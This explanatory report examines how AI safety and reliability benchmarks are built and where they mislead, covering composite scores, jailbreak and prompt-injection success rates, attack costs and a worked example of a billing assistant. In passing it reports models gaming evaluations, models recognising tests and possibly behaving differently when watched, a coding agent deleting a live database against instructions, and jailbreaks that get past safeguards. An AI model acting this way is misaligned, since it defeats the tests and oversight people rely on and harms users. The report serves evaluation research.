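With R-Judge's 52.7%, that comes to 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which can tell safe sessions from unsafe ones at least somewhat. A plain average of the success rates on the two kinds of session would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

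A model can also score well on safety because it is incapable. Llama 3.1 8B came first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which scores how little of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. The same model came second to last at resisting instructions hidden in the data it reads. Weakness can't be the whole explanation for its AgentHarm score, because the similarly weak Mistral Nemo did badly on that test. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44, so greater capability doesn't change every safety score in the same direction. All these correlations come from small groups of models, and an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when there were 18.

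*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared general knowledge with attack success across ten models and ten languages. Better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average. So a model is not noticeably easier to attack in the languages it handles less well, after allowing for differences between the languages themselves. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues, who studied differences between models, because subtracting each model's average removes those differences.

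Emmerson and colleagues let dashboard users put capability into the score on purpose. With safety s, capability c and a weight w that the user chooses, the score is

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

At equal weights, a capable model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores 57, while a weak one with s = 50 and c = 10 scores 67. That ranking is reasonable for someone worried about how much damage a model could do if misused, but it would make little sense for choosing a billing assistant.

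### Second overall, with a 59% guessing rate

General rankings can hide weaknesses just as safety scores do. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in November 2026, behind Claude Fable 5.2. On the firm's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and has a guessing rate of 59%, about 24% of its responses are wrong, and it admits not knowing in the other 16%.

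The overall score can rise while guessing gets worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained five points on the overall index, but its guessing rate was eight points higher. The firm may have changed the knowledge test in between. The overall index also varies between versions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on it in September and 57 on the November version.

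AA-Omniscience's aggregate score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points when the test appeared in 2025, despite a guessing rate of 88%. It got 53% right, so about 40% were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8, with 36% right and about 31% wrong. Gemini led because its extra right answers outnumbered its extra wrong ones. A company that weighs wrong answers more than twice as heavily as right ones would rank Claude first.

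The guessing rate alone is no better as a ranking. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that almost always said "I don't know" would also do very well. The page lists accuracy, guessing rate and the combined score separately, which is much more useful than giving any one of them.

Some weaknesses may not appear in any of these numbers. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, partly because the model had trouble working out what users wanted. One blogger's collection of reactions is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but a buyer who saw only the ranking wouldn't know to check for it.

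### What better design can fix

Composite scores are useful because it is hard to compare 18 models on 19 benchmarks at once, and because averaging several tests of the same thing reduces noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between two of their refusal tests, so combining those two loses little information. They could estimate each of their three factors from 25 well-chosen prompts, and the prompts for all three together made up less than 2% of the full set. Publishing three scores instead of one would therefore take very little extra testing.

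Some rankings also hold under any weights. Anthropic beats OpenAI in all four categories of Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, so every weighted average of those categories puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The weights can change the order of two products only when each scores higher in at least one category. A publisher could mark which places in its ranking depend on the weights.

Lonkar accepts composite scores for ranking systems that have already met minimum requirements, but not for deciding whether they meet them. Under this rule, a system needs a high enough overall score and must also pass a separate gate for each critical kind of error. It passes a gate only if the upper confidence bound on that error rate is below a limit set in advance. Good results elsewhere therefore can't make up for failing a gate. The rule also handles severity fairly well, because the company can set a much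 lower limit for leaked accounts than for clumsy answers.

Lonkar warns that several separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all of them hold. That matters if the company publishes the bounds as a set, but less for a yes-or-no decision, because a product that exceeds any one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing that gate. However, requiring a product to pass every gate also rejects more good products. If a good product has an independent 90% chance of passing each of seven gates, it passes all seven only 48% of the time, unless the company tests more.

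*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses gates to judge AI advice for industrial plants. Advice that breaks a procedure or exceeds the system's authority gets no overall score and stays out of the ranking, even if the diagnosis behind it is correct. The share of excluded advice has to appear beside the ranking. Otherwise, a system that gives unacceptable advice half the time could look excellent because only the other half is scored.

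A scoring rule can also be too strict. Artificial Analysis reports results on GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents that gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each, and a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would score about the same. This rule makes sense if every criterion is essential, but it penalizes a trivial omission as much as a disastrous one.

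A company can fix the prevalence problem with weights based on its own usage records, and a public ranking can let buyers enter their own weights. Explaining the score's limits is harder. In a survey of 21 people who tried Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't.

A safety score leaves out any hazard that nobody tested, whatever formula produces it. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only known risks, with prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, and two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. More than two-thirds of the benchmarks use a single prompt and a single reply, so an average of their results, however they are weighted, would reveal little about how a product handles the tenth message of a billing dispute.

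## Do test scores predict failures in use and under attack?

People who choose a product by its test score expect the product that failed less often in the test to fail less often for them. Few benchmarks come with evidence that this holds, and researchers built many of them to compare models in published experiments rather than to predict failures in use.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* counts a benchmark as failing when it leads its user to a wrong or unsupported decision about a model. The researchers read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways this could happen, along with 196 measures that make such failures less likely or less serious. Their BenchRisk method rates a benchmark from 0 to 100 on five dimensions. The table gives the scores of AILuminate and of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

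| Dimension | What it covers | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | whether the test covers the uses it claims to cover | 51 | 50 |
| Intelligibility | whether users understand the results correctly | 86 | 39 |
| Consistency | whether a repeat would give about the same score | 81 | 62 |
| Correctness | whether something biases the score | 77 | 36 |
| Longevity | whether the score keeps its meaning over time | 75 | 11 |

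Each way of failing starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, which the researchers estimate cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate's score gains the difference, 0.56 points. If two measures each halve the likelihood of the same failure, a quarter of that likelihood remains. A benchmark that dealt with every known failure in a dimension would score 100.

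These numbers are expert estimates, and nobody has measured whether the restriction makes a misleading result 70% less likely. Experts also disagreed about the simpler question of which measures a benchmark had taken. When five of the researchers separately checked one benchmark against the list of 196 measures, all five agreed on 117. Their overall agreement was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AILuminate ranked first of the 26 benchmarks, and someone who worked on BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate. MLCommons designed AILuminate for buyers and keeps its prompts secret, which could explain the high score without any bias, but an outside rating would be more convincing. Under the plan for future versions, benchmark developers would score their own benchmarks without supplying evidence, which would make the ratings even less independent.

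Longevity is by far the weakest dimension. Only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scored above 28. The researchers compared longevity scores with the history of seven older benchmarks and found that models improved more slowly on the private ARC-AGI puzzles than on the others. They acknowledge that seven benchmarks are far too few to draw a conclusion. BenchRisk can therefore give a buyer reasons to distrust a score, but it can't show how far the score is from the failure rate in use.

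### Test rates and real traffic

OpenAI has made that comparison for its own models. Williams and colleagues, whose replayed conversations forecast most of GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates to within a factor of two to five, also evaluated one of the company's existing types of test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13 cases, about as often as chance would, while replayed ordinary conversations predicted it in 12.

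Although the result comes from only thirteen cases at one company, it should worry anyone who relies on a score from hard prompts. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but testers chose them because they are unusual, and a model can get better at unusual requests while getting worse at common ones.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. This doesn't show that the forecast rates are accurate. The correlation will be high whenever the forecasts place common failures above rare ones, and it would be 1 even if every forecast were exactly a tenth of the actual rate.

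To check that the simulated environment caused most of the large errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through it. Most of those errors remained, even though the users' requests were the same. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The company with the billing assistant could probably get close to such a copy, because it can replay old disputes with the same policy documents and a copy of each customer's account.

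Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things outside the conversation. For its coding agent, OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool replies. A judge model tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of this information. This is a good start, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will fail equally often with real and imitated tools.

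Because outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehavior 63.9% of the time. An independent tester could use WildChat to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to rank two similar products.

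All of this concerns a limited part of ChatGPT's use. The data exclude business accounts, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files.

### Why a good score can mislead

Developers may have trained a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, in which case the score partly measures memory. A score can also mislead when the questions haven't leaked. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a product on the same 500 prompts, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. The luckiest version will typically fail about five times. If the developer releases that version and publishes its result, buyers see a failure rate of 1% instead of 2%. Retesting the version on new prompts would remove this advantage. BenchRisk counts unlimited test runs as a failure because they allow this kind of selection.

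Some models get good scores by exploiting the test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports how often the startup Gray Swan found that models sought a high score without completing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. The rates could be quite different in ordinary benchmarks, but a high score from Gemini 3.8 Flash needs more checking.

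A model can also behave differently because it detects a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own sessions as tests or real use. It correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions from each conventional test. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, largely because some users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The figure for replayed conversations was 5.1%, so replaying real use largely avoids the problem.

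Models recognize a test more easily when asked than they notice one unprompted. In 26.8% of sessions testing for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. If recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, the test result can be far from the rate in use. For example, a model might recognize 99% of tests and behave perfectly in those, but misbehave in 1% of the sessions it believes are real. Testing would then show a misbehavior rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in use.

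Newer models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. According to Forkast, the testing firm Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. These scores alone can't show whether the models behave equally well in use, or whether the newer one behaves worse in use and better when it notices a test.

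Monitoring the product in use avoids some of this uncertainty. OpenAI monitors every session in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, but it found this model harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. That could weaken measurements after release too, because graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception.

Updates can stop test scores from predicting failures in use, even when the product's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehavior rates and found that the typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did between one model and the next. OpenAI had updated its instructions and other settings during that time, and users' requests may also have changed. For the categories with the largest changes, however, switching models mattered more.

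### Incidents with no denominator

News reports provide evidence of failures in real use, but they rarely include enough information to calculate a failure rate. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to make no changes. Pan and colleagues give another example, a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that cited nonexistent references.

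Each incident proves that a kind of failure can happen, so an engineer should add it to the list of failures to prevent and test for. But the incidents don't show how often these failures happen. One deletion by Replit's agent would suggest a rate of about 1 in 10,000 if the agent had completed 10,000 comparable sessions, but about 1 in ten million if it had completed ten million. The number of failures is also uncertain, because most customers who get a wrong answer about a fare don't take the airline to a tribunal, and many probably never discover the error.

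Very heavily used products will have some serious incidents even at tiny failure rates. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in a billion messages happens two or three times a day. The number of incidents can also rise while a product improves. If use triples and incidents double, the rate per message has fallen by a third.

Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes but not to calculate rates. They want incident registries to record how many systems are in service and how many hours they run or tool calls they make. Companies already have most of these figures, so the main obstacle is that they don't publish them.

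### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker searches for whatever makes the product fail and tries something else when the company fixes it. No fixed operational profile describes this behavior, so the company can't estimate a failure rate for attacks from a sample of last month's conversations.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with pass@k. When p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A product that resists 99.9% of attacks may therefore offer little protection against someone who can run thousands of automated attempts in an afternoon.

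The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the 0.1% comes from one harmful request in 1,000 that always works while the rest never do, repeating a request that has failed achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The company can limit the number of attempts. If it detects 5% of them and closes the account each time, an attacker has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and needs about 50 accounts to get back to a 63% chance. A test of the model alone would not measure this protection or the weakness that remains if new accounts are free.

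### How far scores fall under attack

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes v0.5, the first version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. A *jailbreak* is an input that a user writes to get around a product's safety restrictions. Testers measured each system's share of acceptable answers to ordinary harmful prompts, then measured it again after applying a set of publicly known attacks. MLCommons calls the difference between the two shares the "resilience gap".

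All 39 text systems scored lower under attack, and 35 fell by at least one grade. The average fall was 19.8 percentage points for the text systems and 25.3 for five systems that accept both text and images. Three of the text systems had a safety grade of Very Good, but MLCommons graded none of the 39 above Good for resisting attacks.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is much less certain because the AI judge makes errors. MLCommons gives the judge a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If this means that the judge misses 17.1% of violations and wrongly flags 29.7% of acceptable answers, a system with a true violation rate p would have a reported rate of 0.297 + 0.532p. A system with no violations would then have a reported rate of about 30%, and any measured difference in violation rates would be 53% of the true difference. The average fall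 of 19.8 points would correspond to a real fall of about 37 points.

MLCommons used the same judge before and during the attacks, but, as with AILuminate's grades, that doesn't cancel the judge's errors. The judge may well make different mistakes on the odd answers that attacks produce. MLCommons accepts that the error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions. The test used only English and a single message per attack, and the published results don't identify the systems, so v0.5 is better evidence about the market than about any one product.

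### Comparing attack success rates

An *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Researchers often use it to claim that one product is safer than another or that a new attack is stronger than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence often doesn't support such claims.

In their example, a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. These figures can show that the new attack is better only if they estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial could not show that a new treatment is better by comparing two-year survival under it with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients it had. Tests of attacks can easily have the same flaw if they allow each attack a different number of attempts. An attack that works 40% of the time succeeds at least once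 in two independent attempts 64% of the time, so one extra attempt could explain almost the whole difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues used 100 harmful requests to show how much repeated attempts matter. The average success rate of a single attempt was nearly the same at most temperatures, but success rates varied much more between requests as the temperature rose. A test with one attempt per request can't measure this variation, which determines how much an attacker gains by trying again.

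The measurement must also be accurate, and a shared judge doesn't ensure this. Suppose two attacks each succeed 40% of the time and the judge catches 95% of the successes. If it wrongly counts 5% of the failed attempts as successes for one attack and 40% for the other, perhaps because the second produces long, confused answers, the measured success rates will be 41% and 62%.

To prevent such mistakes, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they draw from and in what proportions, and what the attacker knows and can do. The proportions partly replace the missing operational profile. They let two testers measure the same thing, though they don't describe what real attackers will ask.

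An attack's success rate can change greatly depending on whether the attacker sends one message or holds a conversation. Cisco tested 15 models both ways. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with conversations, and against Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. Against Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by almost 35 percentage points. Since the rate can rise or fall, no standard correction can convert one figure into the other.

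Gray Swan's results for hidden instructions, which an attacker plants in material an agent reads, raise a similar question. UA.News gives the probability of compromise across 15 attacks as 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If 94.3% is the average success rate of an attack, Nvidia's model fails against almost every attempt. If it is the chance that at least one of 15 independent attacks works, each attack succeeds about 17% of the time. Gemini is much safer under either reading, but a company estimating its own risk would need to know which one is right.

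### Measuring effort instead

A safe with the American TL-15 rating has withstood testers with common tools for 15 minutes of working time. The rating doesn't mean that nobody can break in, but it lets a buyer judge whether an alarm would bring help within that time.

The same approach suits AI products because it counts what an attacker spends on attempts. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds once in 1,000 times, an attacker spends $10 on average per success. If the provider closes accounts, so that the attacker needs a new $5 account every 20 attempts, the average rises to about $260, even though the model's attack success rate is the same.

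In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend on its automated toolkit to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains included chemical, biological and cyber attacks. In July 2026 it published results for four models:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
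|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a lower limit, like the bound from a test with no failures, so the table can't show which of the last two models is stronger. The difference between them and Grok 4.5 is too large for small changes in method to explain.

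The figures still depend on the attacker. FAR.AI assumed someone making little effort and held back some attacks. It found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold. Someone who needs a single harmful answer could succeed for less than the price of a method that works on most requests. That price also covers only discovering a jailbreak, so once somebody publishes one, the next attacker pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it. A useful rating would therefore include the attacker's skill, tools and goal, as well as the date.

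The test date matters because a new version can be easier to attack than the old one. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that both had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Thezvi describes the problem as partly mitigated, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the $14,000 figure applies to either new model.

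## What should a product-level reliability score say?

Suppose the company behind the billing assistant has finished a test and has to decide what to publish (all figures here are invented). It took a random sample of 600 independent conversations with the current version, and experts graded every one. They found 18 minor failures, such as a confusing explanation; five serious ones, such as a wrong late fee; and no critical ones, such as showing a customer someone else's account. The company requires that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious or critical failure, and it has added a limit of 0.1% for critical failures alone.

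| Kind of failure | Number in 600 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Limit | Evidence meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 23 | 3.8% | 5.4% | none | – |
| Serious or critical | 5 | 0.8% | 1.75% | 2.5% | yes |
| Critical | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | no |

The simplest headline score is the success rate, 96%. An assistant that leaked 23 accounts in 600 conversations would get the same score. The company could also weight failures by severity, as the Princeton safety metric does, with 0.25 for a minor failure, 0.5 for a serious one and 1 for a critical one. The same conversations would then score 98.8%.

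The result of a threshold rule depends on whether the company compares observed rates or upper bounds with its limits. The assistant passes on observed rates, because 0.8% is below 2.5% and zero is below 0.1%. Lonkar's rule uses the upper bounds, so the assistant passes on serious failures but doesn't qualify on critical ones. A bounded claim gives both upper bounds: with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.75% of conversations end in a serious or critical failure, and fewer than 0.5% in a critical one.

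The company has 600 conversations without a critical failure and would need about 3,000 to support the 0.1% claim, so missing the critical limit doesn't mean that the assistant leaks accounts. But at 144,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 720 critical failures a month, and even the 0.1% limit would allow 144. A company that could tolerate only one a month would need about 430,000 conversations without a critical failure, or three months of traffic.

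### One grade or several numbers

The best argument for a single grade is that most buyers can't use anything more complicated. MLCommons argues that businesses, including small ones, need standards that reduce their uncertainty before they will let an AI agent with access to company data negotiate prices. A small firm has no statistician to compare upper bounds, but it can compare two grades in a few seconds. A single grade also gives vendors a reason to compete for a better one.

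A grade is therefore good for narrowing down a list of products. It is much less useful to an insurer, who needs to know how often failures happen and what they cost. It also doesn't help a company decide which conversations its staff should handle.

In their comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University recommended a profile of several numbers, including the distribution of failure severity and the worst outcomes. They pointed out that the same result can suit one use and not another. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough if a person checks its work, but inadequate if it acts alone. A company that sees only a grade can't tell which uses the product is good enough for.

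The drawback of a profile is that someone has to interpret it. Two sensible buyers could reach opposite decisions about a product with a 96% success rate, five serious failures and no critical ones. Vendors can also advertise whichever number looks best.

NIST (2025) tried a compromise called a measurement tree, which combines different kinds of results into a summary that users can explore and customize. A buyer could trace a 96% score back to the five serious failures. This is better than an unexplained total, but the total still depends on how someone combined the results. Many buyers will also never look at the results behind it.

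### Minimum requirements and human review

Lonkar's rule ranks only the products that meet every critical limit. A buyer can apply the rule to reject a product, and a regulator could apply it to permit or refuse a use.

The rule can also exclude a good product that its vendor hasn't tested enough. That gives vendors a reason to test more, but it favors large companies that can afford to. "Not shown" should therefore appear separately from "failed". Otherwise the billing assistant, with no critical failures in 600 conversations, would look the same as one with 20 critical failures.

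The limits themselves need a justification. Lonkar offers one way to think about them, a rule for deciding when a person should check the output. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that an error remains after the review. Reviewing costs less on average when

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Review saves money when the assistant's critical failure rate is above r + c/L, where r is the critical failure rate after review, c is the cost of a review, and L is the company's loss from a critical failure. Suppose L is $10,000, c is $2, and r is 0.01%. Review then saves money if the assistant's rate is above 0.01% + 0.02% = 0.03%, or about one conversation in 3,300.

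The test can't show whether the company needs reviewers, because the rate could still be as high as 0.5%. Even meeting the 0.1% limit wouldn't show that the assistant can work without review, because the limit is too loose for that with these costs. The company should either tighten the limit or pay about $288,000 a month to have staff check every conversation.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar wants companies to record how often reviewers accept a machine's error and how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one. A company that advertises "human oversight" without these figures hasn't shown how much the oversight helps.

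### A bounded claim and a written case

Zhao's bounded claim suits a company deciding whether to accept one version of a service for one group of customers. For the billing assistant, the best estimate is 1,200 serious or critical failures a month, and the upper bound is about 2,500. An insurer who knew the average cost of those failures could also use these figures to set a cautious premium. For critical failures alone, the range is zero to 720 a month, so an insurer might exclude them or ask for more testing.

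The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting. One organization's remark is weak evidence of what insurers do, but if it is right, the difference between reporting 0% and "below 0.5%" could affect underwriting.

Zhao suggests judging a reliability claim by whether different assessors can reconstruct it from the record. If one assessor counts a transfer to staff as a failure and another doesn't, their failure rates measure different things. This test is demanding enough that most published scores would fail it.

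Bounded claims are hard to compare across vendors, though, because each may cover different customers and tasks. They also assume ordinary use, so Zhao wants separate arguments about safety and security.

A written *reliability case* can cover more. Pan and colleagues describe it as an argument that sets out the operating conditions, the metrics, the test evidence and the changes that require new evidence. A safety case makes the same kind of argument that a product's risk is acceptable.

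The main advantage is that the author can use evidence other than test counts. Ordinary code could restrict the billing assistant to the logged-in customer's account. The assistant then couldn't show anyone else's account unless the login check or the access code failed. Engineers can inspect and test both, which gives much stronger evidence about this kind of leak than another 2,400 clean conversations would. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend limiting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted service account.

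The access code wouldn't stop a thief with a customer's password, so the written case would need a separate argument about stolen accounts. A vendor can also write a persuasive case for a bad product. Reading a case critically takes expertise and time that a small firm usually lacks, though a regulator or a large insurer may have them.

The table shows what each design can help people decide.

| Design | Buyer | Deployer | Regulator | Insurer |
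|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | which products to look at first | very little | which products to inspect first | very little |
| Profile | which product's strengths fit the job | where to place staff | which kinds of failure to investigate | what to ask about |
| Minimum limits, then ranking | which products to reject, then which to prefer | whether to release a version | whether to permit a use | whether to offer cover |
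| Bounded claim | whether the evidence covers its own customers | whether to accept a version for a set period | whether a declared rate has support | the highest plausible number of claims |
| Written case | whether the vendor has addressed the main dangers | which safeguards it must keep | whether the argument holds up | what conditions to attach |

These designs work well together. For the billing assistant, the most useful combination would be bounded claims compared with limits, plus a short written case covering critical failures, which testing alone can hardly rule out. The score could also include a grade if it were based on the limits rather than on an average.

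### The minimum content

Zhao's sample record for the billing assistant includes most of what a reliability score needs. The list below also makes exclusions a separate item. Each item is included because, without it, a misleading result could look sound.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Service and configuration | The company tests a version with a filter that the live assistant doesn't have. |
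| Users | All five serious failures come from 60 small firms in the sample. Their rate is 8.3%, but they see 0.8%. |
| Exposure | The company counts messages instead of conversations. With ten messages per conversation and one bad message in each failed one, 96% becomes 99.6%. |
| Severity classes | Twenty-three leaked accounts and 23 clumsy phrases produce the same score. |
| Upper bound | No critical failures in 600 conversations looks as good as none in 60,000. |
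| Judge | An AI judge misses half of the serious failures, so the company reports five when there were ten. |
| Exclusions | The company leaves out conversations that customers abandoned, which may be the worst ones. |
| Expiry date | The late fee changes in January, and in March a buyer still relies on a test from November. |

Some of these omissions can reverse the decision. Suppose the company had sampled 630 conversations and dropped 30 because the customers gave up. If five of those 30 conversations were serious failures, the true count is ten in 630 and the upper bound is about 2.7%, so the assistant no longer meets the 2.5% limit.

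An imperfect judge can have the same effect. If an AI judge had found the five failures and missed some others, the company would have to divide the bound by the share of failures the judge catches. At 80%, the bound rises from 1.75% to about 2.2%, which is still acceptable. The judge has to catch at least 70% of serious failures for the assistant to pass. (This ignores false alarms, which would make the assistant look worse than it is.)

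The company also has to define the severity classes before anyone sees the results. In a test of 600 conversations, eight serious failures meet the 2.5% limit and nine don't, so reclassifying one wrong late fee as minor can change a rejection into an approval. Zhao recommends explicit reference examples for each class, which would make such a change easier to notice.

The right severity class for an error depends on how people use the answer. In Lonkar's example, a date may matter only moderately in a search index but becomes critical when it sets a legal filing deadline. A wrong due date from the billing assistant might be minor for a customer who pays automatically and serious for one who would incur a late fee. The company can classify errors by their actual consequence or by the worst likely one, as long as it records which it used.

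If the company publishes both upper bounds and wants 95% confidence that both are right, it can calculate each at 97.5% confidence. The bounds then rise to about 1.9% for serious or critical failures and 0.6% for critical ones, and both decisions stay the same.

Most customers don't need to see all of this. A public version could be quite short:

> Version 12 was tested on billing disputes in November, using 600 randomly chosen household and small-business conversations. Experts judged the results, and no conversations were excluded. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 57 conversations have a serious or critical failure, which meets the company's limit. The test found no critical failures but can't rule out a rate of up to 1 in 200, so it doesn't show that the product meets the company's limit for critical failures. This score is valid until January 31 or the next major change, whichever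 comes first.

The full record would contain the configuration, the severity examples, the customer mix and the results for each group. A buyer with unusual customers could then see whether the result applies to them.

### Car safety ratings

MLCommons argues for standard grades by citing the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which rates car safety in stars. According to MLCommons, five-star cars rose from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86% over several decades. This suggests that manufacturers respond to ratings. It is weaker evidence that ratings made roads safer, because laws and technology also changed over those decades.

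Its European counterpart, Euro NCAP, does let a weak area cap the star rating. Under the rules it used from 2009 to 2025, each star level required a minimum score in each of four areas: protecting adults, protecting children, protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and driver-assistance technology. In 2017, the Fiat Punto scored 51% for protecting adults but 0% for driver assistance, and got no stars.

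This is a good model for anyone who wants a single grade. The stars are simple enough for an ordinary buyer, but a manufacturer can't make up for a dangerous weakness with high scores elsewhere. If MLCommons capped AILuminate's overall grade this way, a chatbot rated Poor on self-harm couldn't get Good overall. With a similar cap, the billing assistant couldn't get the top grade until the company had better evidence on critical failures.

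A cap still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the areas and the minimum scores. Each area's score can also hide a weakness of its own. Cars are easier to rate than AI assistants because the model a customer buys stays close to the one the testers crashed, while a company can change its assistant the day after the test.

Stars and grades also leave out the exposure, which the TL-15 rating for safes states in minutes.

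### What NIST asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, published three relevant documents in 2026, and none sets a pass mark for products. The most relevant, the draft AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: defining the purpose and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. Its main audience is technical staff, but NIST also wants comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

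According to the comment from Princeton University, NIST's draft asks evaluators to define what they want to measure, account for variation between test questions and between repeated answers, share details of the evaluation, and qualify their claims. These practices match several items in the minimum content.

NIST published the draft on January 30 and took comments until March 31. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and the practices are voluntary.

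In a companion document from February, AI 800-3, NIST analyzed 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that a more detailed statistical model often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This improves the error bars on a benchmark score but doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

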